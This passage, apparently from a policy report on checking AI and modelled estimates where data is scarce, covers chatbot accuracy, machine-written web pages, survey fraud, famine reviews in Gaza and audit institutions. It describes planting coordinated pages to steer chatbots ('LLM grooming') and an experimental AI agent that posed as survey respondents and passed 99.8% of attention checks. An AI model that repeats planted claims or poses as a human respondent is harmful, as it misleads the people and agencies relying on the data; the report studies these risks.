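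No search tool can retrieve a figure that nobody has collected. The Sustainable Development Goals, which UN members adopted in 2015, contain 169 targets, but the progress assessment in the UN Statistics Division's *SDG monitoring in the AI era* covers only the 139 with trend data. For the other 30, a chatbot can at best report that there is too little data to show a trend. If it gives a number from its training data instead, the user may assume that the number came from the UN.

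Poor official figures are harder to notice than missing ones. If a chatbot quotes a Nigerian state's official population projection and links to its source, the figure will look better supported than it is. UN statisticians review the platform's datasets, but their review cannot replace a population count in the state itself.

Google is also funding some work on the supply of statistics. Its *Supporting Africa's public data infrastructure for the AI Age* describes plans to train national statistical offices and a $1.5 million grant to PARIS21, a partnership that supports statistics in developing countries. The American contract for the Demographic and Health Surveys was worth more than 150 times as much as that grant.

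### Machine-written pages as evidence

People who doubt a figure from a chatbot usually search for another page that gives the same one. On a well-covered subject, a few bad pages make little difference because hundreds of others contradict them. But if only three pages mention a village, and two are machine-written pages that copy the same wrong figure, the search will seem to confirm the error by two to one.

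Small-language editions of Wikipedia are especially vulnerable to bad articles. The Nigerian Pidgin edition has only about 1,600 articles, as Afolabi and colleagues note, so 800 bad ones would make up half of it. The same number would be about 0.01% of English Wikipedia, which has about seven million articles.

In *How AI and Wikipedia have sent vulnerable languages into a doom spiral*, published in MIT Technology Review, Judah (2025) reported that volunteers on four African-language editions of Wikipedia estimated that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations. In the Greenlandic edition, people who did not speak the language had written almost all the articles, and one article gave Canada's population as 41. The problem extends beyond Wikipedia. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, found that machine translation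 makes up a large share of all web text in languages with little online material.

Circular validation can occur without anyone intending to deceive. Suppose a volunteer uses a translation program to create an article about a district, and the program changes 41,000 residents to 4,100. A developer later trains a model on the article, and the model repeats 4,100. A user who looks up the district finds the article and concludes that the model was right, although both figures come from the same mistake.

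Some machine-written reference works are labeled as such. The model GPT-5-mini wrote LLMpedia's *UN Data*, an encyclopedia article about the UN's statistical portal, entirely from memory. A notice at the top warns that the article may contain errors. A human reader will probably see the notice, but software that copies only the claims below it could pass them on without the warning.

### Data voids and deliberate planting

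Golebiewski and boyd (2019) use the term "data voids" for subjects on which a search returns few good results. One of their examples is Sutherland Springs, a small town in Texas. Hardly anyone had searched for its name before a mass shooting there in November 2017. Many people did immediately afterwards, and before reliable reports appeared, activists tried to fill the results with false claims linking the gunman to antifa, a left-wing movement.

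News coverage eventually fills some gaps in the available information, but a remote district or a minor disease may remain thinly documented for years because no newspaper has a reason to write about it. Anyone who wants to mislead a chatbot about such a subject has few other sources to compete with, and can publish the same claim on several sites so that they appear to confirm each other.

Researchers disagree about how often chatbots repeat propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported on the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that spread Russian propaganda. NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network, and they repeated the claims about a third of the time. It concluded that the network was flooding the web to influence AI systems, a practice known as "LLM grooming".

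Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* They tested four chatbots and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited sites in the network. Most answers that cited the sites described the claims as unverified or disputed. The citations were concentrated on questions where reliable sources were scarce, so Alyukov and colleagues attributed them mainly to gaps in the available information rather than to successful manipulation.

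The studies' designs partly explain the difference between a third and 5%. NewsGuard chose claims that the network was already promoting and included prompts that treated them as true, so its result is not an error rate for ordinary questions. It also sells data to AI companies, which gives it a commercial interest in the problem. The second study used a small set of prompts, most of them about a heavily reported war, so it provides little evidence about subjects that hardly anyone covers. An auditor cannot learn from either study how many pages someone has planted about village populations or local diseases.

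The motive makes little difference when an auditor is checking a single answer. The auditor still has to find out whether two pages have separate origins, for example by looking for a named survey or original document behind each. If neither page has one, their agreement is very weak evidence that the answer is correct.

### AI-written answers in surveys

Surveys are a common source of reference data, and AI can contaminate them too. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) report that about a third of the people they asked on an online research platform said they had used AI tools to answer open-ended survey questions. The AI-written answers tended to be more alike and more positive than human ones, so researchers who relied on them would underestimate how much people disagree.

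Fully automated respondents are a more serious threat. Westwood (2025), in *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, built an AI agent that filled in questionnaires while posing as a person with a given age, education and income. It passed 99.8% of the attention checks used to detect careless or automated answers. The experiment shows that such fraud is possible and hard to detect, but it did not measure how many respondents in real surveys are machines.

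Household surveys are less exposed to chatbot-generated answers than cheaper substitutes are, because an interviewer visits the home and speaks to the family. In a scheme that pays volunteers to send in food prices by phone, someone could ask a chatbot for twenty plausible maize prices instead of going to the market. If a price model and the chatbot were trained on the same old market reports, the invented prices might match the model's estimates better than real ones would, so the fraudulent survey would appear to validate a faulty model.

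Some agencies are studying whether AI-generated survey answers could be useful when everyone knows they are artificial. UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, is working with UNICEF, the World Bank, Stanford University and others on SimulacraBench, which tests whether models can predict survey answers they have never seen. UNHCR warns that a model may appear confident exactly when it should be uncertain, and that its answers need checking against data from real communities. If a survey is supposed to contain only human answers, an agency can check it by sending interviewers to a random sample of respondents to confirm that they exist and ask some of the questions again.

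## Whether places with little data need more oversight

The case for checking AI most closely where data is scarcest rests on four premises. AI is most attractive where data is missing, because it fills the gap. It makes more errors there, because developers had less local data to train it on. Officials and auditors are less likely to notice those errors, because they have little to compare them with. The people harmed also have fewer ways to get a mistake corrected.

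### Counting undetected errors

A short formula shows how the first three premises combine:

undetected errors = decisions × error rate × share not caught

Suppose two governments each use AI to make 100,000 decisions a year about who gets aid. In the data-rich country, 5% of decisions are wrong and officials catch 80% of the errors. In the data-poor country, 10% are wrong and officials catch 20%. The last two rows of the table change one number at a time:

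| Country | Error rate | Share caught | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-rich | 5% | 80% | 1,000 |
| Data-poor | 10% | 20% | 8,000 |
| Data-poor, with the same error rate as the data-rich country | 5% | 20% | 4,000 |
| Data-poor, with the same share caught as the data-rich country | 10% | 80% | 2,000 |

Between the two countries the error rate doubles, but the share of errors that nobody catches quadruples, from 20% to 80%. Poor detection therefore contributes more to the difference in undetected errors than the higher error rate does. Even if the system were equally accurate in both countries, the data-poor one would have four times as many undetected errors. To get down to 1,000 undetected errors, the system there would need an error rate of 1.25%, a quarter of the other country's.

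These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If officials in the data-rich country also caught only 20% of errors, they would miss 4,000, and differences in detection would explain none of the remaining gap.

Where to send auditors depends on the cost of a visit as well as the number of hidden errors, and visits cost more in remote places. If auditors visit cases at random, they will find on average one hidden error per 100 visits in the data-rich country and eight in the data-poor one. At $10 a visit, finding an error in the data-rich country costs $1,000. Auditors will find more errors for the same money in the data-poor country as long as a visit there costs less than $80.

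### Where governments want AI and where they use it

Demand for data and AI in places with little data is easy to document. Akwagyiram (2026), in *Bridging Africa's data gap*, argues that a lack of data has held back African economies for decades, and quotes a Ghanaian member of parliament who compares policy without data to guesswork. In a press release, the World Bank (2026) calls AI's capabilities especially valuable in countries where trained professionals, reliable records and public capacity are often limited.

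Governments in poorer countries appear to use AI less, even though a shortage of data makes it attractive. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* found 338 public contracts for AI in government back offices in 19 low-income countries, or about 18 per country, and 11,156 in 40 high-income countries, or about 279 per country. Rich countries may publish more of their contracts, and the count misses tools that governments get for free. But officials in poorer countries also named the quality and availability of data as their main obstacle to using AI internally.

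Using AI less reduces the total harm. If the data-poor country in the example made only 12,500 decisions with AI, it would have 1,000 undetected errors, the same number as the data-rich country. But each decision would still be eight times as likely to contain an undetected error, and a family applying for aid cares about the risk in its own case.

### Whether errors are more frequent

Chatbots are much less accurate on Nigerian statistics than on American ones. The World Bank also describes a medical tool in Nigeria that recommended far too many laboratory tests because its developers had trained it on data from high-income countries. Flood forecasts are the best counterexample, since the World Bank reports that 80 countries, many of them developing, now have free access to Google forecasts comparable to those available in Europe. The study of population maps at dam sites also found no clear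 effect of national income, although its comparison included no rich countries.

Accuracy seems to depend less on a country's income than on how closely the place resembles the training data. That resemblance is likely to be closer for water flow, which follows much the same physics everywhere, than for medical care, because doctors in Lagos and Los Angeles order different tests.

Data scarcity also makes this premise hard to test. Researchers can measure errors only where they have some reference data, and within a poor country those places tend to have better roads, clinics and records than the rest. The measured error rates may therefore understate the errors in unstudied places. An auditor has no good reason to assume that a tool works worse in a district without data, or that it works just as well there.

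### Who notices

The Indian state of Telangana uses a system called Samagra Vedika to match residents' records across several databases and find households it considers too well off for subsidised food. One family lost its grain because an algorithm wrongly recorded that it owned a car, according to an Al Jazeera investigation published by the Pulitzer Center. The Reporters' Collective's *A poor woman is declared rich, a living man dead* reports that the state wrongly denied food to more than 15,000 people. Journalists uncovered these errors. A researcher quoted in Amnesty International's *New technologies in automated social protection systems can threaten human rights* (2024) says such systems are extremely challenging to investigate because they are opaque and no regulation requires the government to open them up.

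Africa also has fewer organisations that look for errors in public information. In 2025 it had 66 active fact-checking groups for 1.5 billion people, while Europe had 139 for 750 million, according to the World Bank. That is one group for every 23 million Africans and one for every 5 million Europeans. This is only indirect evidence, because fact-checkers mostly examine public claims and seldom see individual aid decisions.

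Counts of known AI failures cannot show where failures are rare. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* points out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused harm, relies on media reports and probably misses many incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 incidents in the database, warns that sampling bias heavily affects its statistics. A country with no entries may have reliable systems or no reporters who cover them. Iradukunda's *Strengthening AI Incident Monitoring and Reporting in Africa for Global AI Safety* (2026), published on the database's blog, calls for better reporting from the continent.

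Rich countries with excellent records can also miss errors for years. Between 2015 and 2019, an automated system at the Dutch tax administration wrongly flagged more than 26,000 people for welfare fraud, and the cabinet resigned over it only in 2021. Telangana also had plenty of records, in several databases on its residents, but it did not routinely check whether the software had matched the right records to the right person.

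These cases suggest that detecting errors depends on who is checking and what powers they have, as well as on how much data exists. The World Bank expects mistakes to take longer to find where institutions are weak, which is plausible. But none of this evidence measures the share of errors that officials catch, and the argument depends mostly on that share.

### Getting a mistake corrected

In April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered Telangana to send staff to verify the ration cards it had cancelled. The petitioner had complained that the state cancelled 1.9 million cards without giving the holders a hearing. Some of the cancellations were presumably justified, but families had no chance to object before they lost their rations. The Reporters' Collective describes a widow, Bismillah Bee, who has waited more than seven years for her rations. Officials admitted an error in her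 case, then gave another reason for refusing her.

Regulators in poor countries also have less money to help. The World Bank reports that 43% of data protection authorities in low-income countries strongly disagreed that their budgets were adequate, compared with 15% in high-income countries.

Slow redress increases the harm from each error. If a correction takes three months in one country and three years in another, the same mistake costs a family twelve times as many monthly payments in the second. Weak redress also lowers the share of errors caught, because appeals are one way of catching them. Counting the full effect of weak redress on top of poor detection therefore counts some of the harm twice.

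Slow courts and underfunded regulators harm people whether a clerk or a computer made the mistake, so the remedy is largely a better appeals system for everyone. AI makes redress more urgent, because one faulty rule can produce thousands of appeals at once. Redress can also fail in rich countries. Italy's data protection regulator fined the American company Clearview AI €20 million for processing personal data unlawfully, but the fine remains unenforced and the company has yet to delete the data.

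### When the alternative is a worse guess

Jayesh Ranjan, who headed Telangana's information technology department, defended Samagra Vedika by telling Al Jazeera that the in-person verification it replaced was opaque, depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. If he was right, the old method may have done more harm than the new one. Suppose that officials in the data-poor country, working without AI, would decide 20% of cases wrongly and also catch a fifth of the errors. They would leave 16,000 errors undetected, so an oversight rule that blocked the AI system would double the number of undetected errors.

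Auditors still need to compare the software with the officials, because without measurements nobody can know which is worse. In Telangana, nobody had investigated how well the software caught fraud until the journalists did, according to the Pulitzer Center. An auditor can make the comparison with one random sample of households, by recording what the officials and the software would each decide and then visiting the homes to see which was right.

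The visits would also show whether the two methods fail in different ways. A corrupt clerk harms people in his own district, where the neighbours may know about him, while a faulty rule for matching names can harm people with common names across the whole state.

### The World Bank's position

Strict checks can also delay useful tools. When researchers in Telangana gave farmers monsoon forecasts, the benefits were more than half as large as those of large irrigation schemes, according to the World Bank, so spending a year proving such forecasts accurate first would have meant a year without those benefits. Rigorous evidence takes time to produce and is still rare, so governments that waited for it would adopt almost no AI tools. The Bank cites a review that found 9,762 studies of AI in digital health, of which only 17 gave causal evidence that a tool for frontline care in a low-resource setting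 affected health, quality or efficiency.

The *World Development Report 2026* urges developing countries to adopt AI "with care but without delay". It recommends that governments start with voluntary industry standards, use existing laws against harms, and write new rules that avoid unnecessary barriers. But it also calls for safeguards from the outset, because a visible failure destroys trust faster than successes build it. It says a government should set a minimum level of performance in advance, test the AI tool on local data, reject it if it fails, and repeat the test regularly after deployment. An agency that uses AI to choose aid recipients, for example, could survey a representative sample of the population to check whether recipients are poor and non-recipients are not.

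The Bank considers safeguards compatible with adoption because officials are readier to use AI when they know the rules. In its survey, about 43% of respondents from poorer economies named the absence of policies and standards as a key constraint. But a country without reference data cannot carry out the local test until somebody collects some. The rule against deploying tools that fail the test does not cover tools that nobody has been able to test. Voluntary standards do not fill this gap by themselves, because a company can document its procedures thoroughly without visiting any households to collect reference data.

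A minimum accuracy requirement also ignores cost. The Bank suggests that the phone model in Bangladesh could fail such a requirement, but the researchers who studied the model argue that phone data can still do more good when budgets are small. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* explains that screening one more household by phone costs almost nothing unless the agency has to ask each household for consent.

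Both views can be right, depending on the budget. Suppose an agency has $10 million for a million households and pays each recipient $100. If it visits every household at $5 a visit, it has enough left for 50,000 payments. If 52% of these go to poor families, as with the proxy means test in Bangladesh, 26,000 poor families benefit. With free phone screening, the agency can afford 100,000 payments, and at the phone model's rate, 32% of them would reach poor families, or 32,000. With $20 million, visits would reach 78,000 poor families and phone screening 64,000. The two methods reach the same number at $13 million, assuming their accuracy doesn't change with the number of payments.

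### Auditing or collecting data

An agency could also spend its audit money on new surveys, or on the aid itself. Researchers have seldom compared these options. At least fifty low- and middle-income countries choose aid recipients by proxy means test, yet *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026) found little earlier work that compared spending on the coverage and accuracy of these tests with spending on the programmes that use them. *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) compares improving predictions with screening more people, and concludes that prediction is not always the most valuable investment. If a social worker can visit only 50 families a month, hiring a second one may help more poor families than predicting more accurately which families are poorest.

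An audit is worth paying for only if its result could change what the agency does. Suppose an agency has $1 million for payments of $100, and half of its 10,000 payments reach poor families. For $30,000 it could interview 500 households chosen by its current model and 500 chosen by a rival method, which is enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points in the share who are poor. That money would otherwise fund 300 payments, 150 of them to poor families. If the audit showed that 60% of the households chosen by the rival method were poor, switching would direct 970 more of the remaining 9,700 payments to poor families. The audit is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such a result is above about 15%. If the minister has already decided to keep the current model, the audit cannot help this year's applicants.

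When everyone already knows that a model is bad, measuring its errors again adds little, and the money should go into data for a better one. The same applies to a model trained on a survey so old that nobody trusts it.

A random audit also collects data, which eases the choice between auditing a model and gathering more data. The interviews used to measure a model's errors can also help correct its averages, and developers can train the next version on them. They must then keep some interviews out of training so that the next audit doesn't test the model on data it has already learned from. If developers skip the audit and use every new interview to improve the model, nobody will know how much it improved.

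### More oversight or different oversight

A country can have more undetected errors without needing more of the oversight that works elsewhere. Where records are good, an auditor can check thousands of decisions against tax files without leaving her desk. Where the files are missing or wrong, an auditor who spends twice as long at her desk will find little more. Extra paperwork can also do harm. The World Bank warns that collecting data for an algorithm may fall to frontline staff who already struggle to do their ordinary work. A nurse who fills in audit forms, for example, has less time for patients.

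In the data-poor country of the example, either halving the error rate to 5% or raising the share of errors caught from 20% to 60% would reduce undetected errors from 8,000 to 4,000. Halving the error rate probably requires new training data, which takes years to collect, while catching more errors may only require asking the people affected. A household knows whether it owns a car, so if Telangana had sent a notice with the reason before cancelling each card, many families could have pointed out the mistake. This check needs no reference data, but it doesn't work for people who cannot read the notice or reach the office.

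Random visits show how common errors are and which kinds recur. If auditors visit 300 cases in the data-poor country, they will find only about 24 of the 8,000 hidden errors, so most of the benefit comes when the agency uses the findings to change the faulty rule.

Tests may also have to cover the whole system, not just the model. *Benchmarking AI for low-resource contexts* (Pant, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes tools in India that screen for lung disease from recordings of speech and coughs. The models' scores stayed stable in controlled tests, but predictions became less reliable in the field, where staff recorded patients in noisy rooms with different microphones. The paper recommends testing the system on the phones and networks that staff will use, and publishing the worst result for any site or group alongside the average. Each tool would then get one of four labels, from "not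 ready" to "scale candidate". The lead authors work for Wadhwani AI, which builds such tools, so an outside body would have to confirm the labels.

### Three rules for a deployer

An agency that wants to use an AI tool but has no local evidence of its accuracy has three basic options. It can wait until somebody proves the tool accurate, start at once with a duty to check random cases, or limit the tool to decisions that the agency can reverse.

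Suppose a test takes six months and gives the same answer whether or not the tool is in use. After that, the agency keeps a good tool and drops a bad one under either of the first two rules, so these rules differ only in what happens during the test. The agency should wait if it expects using the tool in those months to do more harm than good.

Waiting is best for a tool that sets drug doses for newborns. Say the tool has an 80% chance of preventing 10 serious dosing errors a month and a 20% chance of causing 100 more. Over six months, it would be expected to prevent 48 errors (0.8 × 10 × 6) and cause 120 (0.2 × 100 × 6). The clinics can test the tool safely by having a pharmacist compare its doses with the correct ones, without giving the tool's doses to any patient.

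Starting at once is better when, for example, an agency is paying 20,000 families a month after a flood and would otherwise choose them by district. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model using phone data would direct 2,000 more payments a month to the poorest families, and a 20% chance that it would direct 1,000 fewer. The expected gain is 1,400 payments a month, so if the agency waited six months, the poorest families would miss an expected 8,400 payments. Togo faced a similar choice with its Novissi cash programme during the pandemic. The duty to check matters because, without it, the agency would never learn which outcome it got. Each month it should interview random samples of the families it paid and the families it refused. Before the launch, it should set aside money for these interviews and decide what result would make it return to choosing by district.

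Sometimes neither kind of test is possible. If fighting has closed a district, no team can count its residents, and a map's estimate of 60,000 people may be badly wrong. A health agency can still use the estimate to decide how many vaccine doses to store at a depot outside the district, because if only 40,000 people come, it can send the other 20,000 doses elsewhere. A government should not use the same estimate to decide how many members of parliament the district elects, because an error would leave some people underrepresented until seats are next redistributed.

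The third rule is easy to abuse, because many decisions look reversible on paper. A clerk can reinstate a ration card in minutes, but that doesn't restore the seven years of food Bismillah Bee lost. The deployer has to measure how long a correction takes in practice and what the person loses in the meantime. In Telangana, a reversible use of the software would have been to select households for inspection, with every family keeping its card until the inspector had visited.

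## Public bodies that review estimates and algorithms

An agency that promises to check its own decisions may drop the checks when money runs short, or withhold a bad result. A separate public body can do the checks instead, but it must be independent of whoever produced the estimate and of anyone who gains from a high or low figure. It needs access to the data and code, staff who can understand them, freedom to publish what it finds, and the power to stop people using a figure or an algorithm that fails its checks.

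Suppose a health ministry asks a university to review a model that decides which villages get a clinic. If the university sees only the finished map, it cannot tell that the model relies on a twenty-year-old census. If it discovers this but its contract forbids publication, the villagers will not find out. If it publishes but nobody has to act on the findings, the ministry can keep using the model.

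### The Famine Review Committee

The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), a partnership that includes the UN's food agencies, ranks hunger on a five-phase scale. Its Famine Review Committee checks findings that an area has reached the highest phase, famine. These findings come from surveys, clinic records and expert judgement rather than machine learning. But like an auditor of AI estimates in places with little data, the committee has to judge a number that hardly anyone has been able to measure.

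An area is in famine when it crosses three thresholds, which Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* lists:

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Households with an extreme lack of food | 20% |
| Children with acute malnutrition | 30% |
| Deaths from starvation, or from disease that malnutrition makes worse | 2 per 10,000 people a day |

The IPC classifies an area as in famine "with solid evidence" if there is clear and compelling evidence on all three thresholds, according to its fact sheet (IPC, 2025). Famine "with reasonable evidence" requires direct evidence that the area has crossed two thresholds and a judgement from the wider evidence that it has probably crossed the third, according to FEWS NET (2025), a famine-warning service. The weaker category exists because people can die while analysts wait for proof. At the famine threshold, a district of 500,000 people loses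 100 a day, so 3,000 more people would die during a survey that takes a month.

A review starts when the analysts for a country conclude that an area is in famine or cannot agree whether it is. The IPC's central support unit or one of its partner organisations can also start one. Staff from the IPC and its partners first go through the worksheets and list the main problems. As far as possible, these staff took no part in the original analysis. Outside experts then examine the worksheets and the raw data, question the analysts, and confirm or reject the classification. The IPC publishes their report but does not declare famine itself. According to Devex, the country's government and UN agencies typically do that together.

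In Yemen in 2022, analysts extrapolated from data for Abs district to Midi and Haradh. The IPC Famine Review Committee (2022) judged the extrapolation implausible and found no body of evidence for famine in those two districts. Satellite wealth maps extrapolate in much the same way when they cover places that no interviewer has visited, but usually no comparable committee reviews them.

### The Gaza classification and its critics

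On 22 August 2025, after an 18-day review, the IPC Famine Review Committee concluded, with reasonable evidence, that famine was occurring in Gaza Governorate. Its *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) explains that war and restrictions on access had prevented any population survey of malnutrition. The committee relied instead on upper-arm measurements that health workers had taken from children during vaccination campaigns, feeding programmes and clinic visits.

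Measuring arm circumference usually identifies fewer malnourished children than the standard method, which compares weight with height, so the IPC allows a threshold of 15% for arm measurements instead of 30%. When that threshold is crossed, analysts must also consider causes such as disease, and how the two measures relate in the region, before concluding that malnutrition has reached famine level. The committee calculated that prevalence by weight and height was 1.9 times prevalence by arm circumference in nine Middle Eastern surveys. Dividing 30% by 1.9 gives about 16%, close to the 15% threshold.

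Three weeks later, COGAT and Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published a detailed rebuttal, *Politics Disguised as Science* (2025). COGAT is the Israeli defence body that coordinates civilian affairs in the Palestinian territories, so both publishers belong to a government that was fighting the war. The rebuttal puts the ratio at 1.3, which would raise the arm-measurement threshold to about 23%.

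The choice of calculation can make a large difference. Suppose three surveys find malnutrition rates of 4%, 10% and 20% by weight and height, and 4%, 5% and 18% by arm circumference. Dividing the median of the first set by the median of the second gives 2.0, but calculating each survey's ratio and taking the median gives 1.1. The IPC Famine Review Committee used the first method. In its later reply, *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025), it acknowledged that other methods can give somewhat different results. It also pointed out that it had used the 15% threshold in all its Gaza reviews since March 2024, most of which had not found famine-level malnutrition.

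The committee estimated that malnutrition in Gaza Governorate was doubling about every four weeks. At that rate, prevalence would rise from 15% to 23% in about two and a half weeks. If the committee was right about the trend, the dispute over the threshold mainly affects when prevalence would reach it.

But the critics also dispute the trend. They cite a complete July dataset with a malnutrition rate of 12.2%, and argue that prevalence fell during the month. If prevalence was instead doubling every four weeks, and the samples from each half of July were equal in size, the 12.2% average would mean about 10% in the first half and 14% in the second, just below the 15% threshold. Small differences in which records the committee included, and how it dated them, could therefore have decided whether prevalence passed the threshold.

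The critics found that the figures in the report's annex did not match its charts. By their account, the committee then said it had used a later, unpublished dataset. They allege that this dataset restored samples previously excluded for poor quality and changed the date of the largest one. The committee replied in December that aid groups update the database almost daily, that it had asked for half-monthly figures, and that the resulting differences were minor and changed no classification. The committee's explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check it without a saved copy of the dataset as it was on the day of the analysis.

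It is also unclear whether the screened children were representative. Sick children may have been more likely to attend, which would make the malnutrition rate look too high. But many of the children were receiving extra food, and screening often left out those already in treatment, both of which would make the rate look too low. The committee concluded that, on balance, the data probably understated malnutrition. Nobody could measure the net effect without a random sample. Aid organisations had planned a household survey during the ceasefire in early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could carry it out.

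The critics also contested the evidence on food. They said that one July survey found extreme hunger in 36% of households and another found it in 12%, on either side of the 20% threshold, and that the committee relied mainly on the higher figure. The committee's recommendations include making the Arabic wording of hunger questions consistent between organisations and investigating why different measures of food shortage disagreed. Anyone combining two surveys whose results differ by a factor of three should first check whether they used the same question.

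The committee had no direct measurement of hunger-related deaths for the period. Gaza's health ministry had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition by 15 August and was reporting about six a day. The critics calculate that famine in Gaza City alone would have caused 100 to 200 deaths a day. By that calculation, if there was famine in the city, the reports missed at least 94% of the deaths there, even if all six reported each day were in the city.

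The committee expected a large undercount because many people died at home and doctors might record only the wound when malnutrition had prevented a patient from recovering. An earlier study, which ended in January 2025, had found a total death rate about twice the ministry's figure. That supports some undercounting, but not a gap this large. However, the ministry's records leave out most deaths without injuries, so the gap could be much wider for hunger deaths than for deaths overall.

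The "reasonable evidence" category allows this kind of inference about deaths, provided the evidence on food and malnutrition is direct. The classification may well have been right, since the committee's reasons for expecting undercounts are sound. But the evidence on food and malnutrition was less solid than the definition suggests, because it came from conflicting surveys and a non-random sample of children.

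### Independence, access and blank areas

The committee's members have the necessary skill and must not have taken part in the analysis they review. The committee is less than fully independent, though, because IPC staff chair it and provide its secretariat. One of two new members who attended the Gaza review had led a study that the report cites as evidence of undercounted deaths. This doesn't break the committee's rules and may be hard to avoid in a small field, but someone else should have judged how much weight the study deserved.

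The Israeli critics accuse some committee members of holding partisan views on the war. The committee names its members, so others can investigate such accusations. The NYC Food Policy Center's *A Brief History of Famine Declaration, and a Perspective on Gaza* argues that naming them helps accountability. It also notes that in December 2024 the United States pushed for the retraction of a famine warning for north Gaza. Experts may therefore face pressure from several sides, whatever the evidence shows.

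The committee can examine raw data but cannot collect any. It thought conditions in North Gaza were as bad as in Gaza Governorate or worse, but left the area unclassified because it had too little evidence. TRT World's *UN* (2025) reports that IPC analysts thought conditions in the besieged Sudanese town of Dilling resembled those in Kadugli, where they had found famine, but lacked the data to classify Dilling. According to UN News' *Sudan*, an alert in October 2026 gave malnutrition rates of 38% and 30.8% in two camps in South Darfur, and the committee again said it had too little survey data for a full analysis.

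Refusing to classify such places keeps the committee from endorsing a guess, but it also lets a government or an armed group prevent a famine finding by keeping surveyors out. North Gaza and Dilling, for example, are not on the list of classified famines. Missing data can also distort totals. An annual international report counted 266 million people in 47 countries facing acute hunger in 2025. The figure was close to the previous year's largely because the report covered fewer countries, according to Down To Earth's *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver* (2026).

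The committee also projected famine in two more governorates by the end of September 2025. In its December reply, it argued that a projection should count as effective, not inaccurate, if it prompts aid that prevents the famine. That is reasonable, but it makes a mistaken forecast hard to recognise. The committee did list its assumptions about fighting and aid, so a later reviewer can check whether they held. If they did and famine still did not occur, the forecast was wrong.

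### Disclosure under the GATHER guidelines

Since 2016, the Guidelines for Accurate and Transparent Health Estimates Reporting (GATHER) have asked producers of modelled health estimates to publish their exact datasets. Doing so would have settled part of the Gaza dispute. A working group convened by the World Health Organization wrote the guidelines, mainly for estimates that combine several data sources to compare countries or track changes over time.

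GATHER has 18 items. Producers must define what they are estimating, name their funders, describe every data source and explain why they left others out. They should identify data with important biases and provide their inputs in a form that others can easily analyse. They must describe each step of the calculation, explain how they chose the final model and say how others can get the code. They must also publish a measure of uncertainty, say which sources of error it leaves out, and explain why an estimate has changed since the last edition.

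This last item would have helped with Papua New Guinea's disputed population estimate, although GATHER applies only to health figures. It would also help when a new machine-learning model doubles a country's estimated malaria deaths, because readers could tell whether the disease had spread or the analysts had changed their method.

The World Health Organization has adopted the GATHER guidelines, and some medical journals require authors to submit a completed checklist. But the checklist is weak evidence of compliance, because authors fill it in themselves, usually by giving the page where each item appears. An editor can quickly confirm that the page discusses data exclusions, but checking whether it lists all of them would take much longer.

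Producers can also comply fully with the guidelines without giving auditors everything they need. If producers cannot legally share some data, they may name the institution that holds it. They must report tests of the model's performance only if they ran any. The guidelines ask for the code but do not explicitly mention a trained neural network's weights, the numbers it learned from the data. Without the weights, an outsider may have to retrain the model and could get somewhat different results.

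A producer could satisfy all 18 GATHER items and still publish a figure that is wrong by half. For example, a team might disclose that it tested its estimates of child deaths against the same surveys it used to build the model. The error would remain until someone noticed the circular validation and ran an independent test. GATHER provides much of the access a reviewer needs, but it does not provide a reviewer, a budget or the power to withdraw the estimate.

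### National statistical offices

A national statistical office can provide some of what GATHER lacks. It usually has a legal right to collect data, it knows the weaknesses of its own surveys, and it can decide whether a modelled figure becomes an official one. It can also publish a figure as experimental, which warns ministries not to rely on it too heavily.

Statistical offices often help to produce the estimates they approve. When insecurity kept census workers out of parts of Burkina Faso in 2019, the national statistics institute worked with WorldPop to estimate the missing population from buildings in satellite images. This was a sensible way to fill the gap, and the institute's local knowledge probably improved the estimates. But because the institute had helped to make them, its approval was not an outside review.

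Staff shortages can make a statistics office's approval of an estimate a formality. An office with two statisticians who can read the model's code may need them for the next census. If the only people in the country who understand a population model work for the foreign university that built it, the office can compare the results with its expectations but can't find a mistake in the calculation. It may also hesitate to reject an estimate that a donor has paid for when the government has no other figure.

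Current guidance lists what offices should check, but they still need staff to do the checking. In 2022, specialists from several countries published a quality framework for statistical algorithms, including machine learning. Its criteria are whether an algorithm is accurate, whether people can understand how its inputs affect its results, whether others can reproduce those results, how quickly it produces figures, and whether it is worth the cost. Accuracy is the hardest to assess where data is scarce, because checking it requires a count of people to compare the results with, while an office can test speed, cost and reproducibility without one. Later guidance on large language models from the UN Economic Commission for Europe covers the risks of invented answers and leaks of confidential data.

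Public bodies can lose their political independence even in countries with plenty of skilled staff. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after the bureau published weak employment figures. Officials who saw this may hesitate to reject a model whose results please the government.

A separate regulator accredits Britain's official statistics, although it belongs to the same public authority as the main statistical office. When too few people answered the Labour Force Survey in 2023, its estimates lost their accredited status, and the office later published them as statistics in development. The change gave users a clear warning, but many had no good alternative to the figures. Accreditation therefore works best when the regulator also explains which uses the weaker figures can support.

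### State audit offices

State audit offices examine how governments spend money and run programmes. They usually report to parliament rather than to the ministries they audit, and the law typically lets them demand documents. Private AI auditors often have access only if a client or a law grants it.

In May 2022 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a review of nine algorithms used by Dutch public bodies. It had developed its criteria the year before, and they cover five areas:

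| Area | Typical question |
|---|---|
| Governance | Who is responsible for the algorithm, and what is it for? |
| Model and data | Does the agency monitor the quality of the results and check for bias? |
| Privacy | Does the agency handle personal data lawfully? |
| IT controls | Who can change the system or see its data? |
| Ethics | Has the agency considered fairness and human control? |

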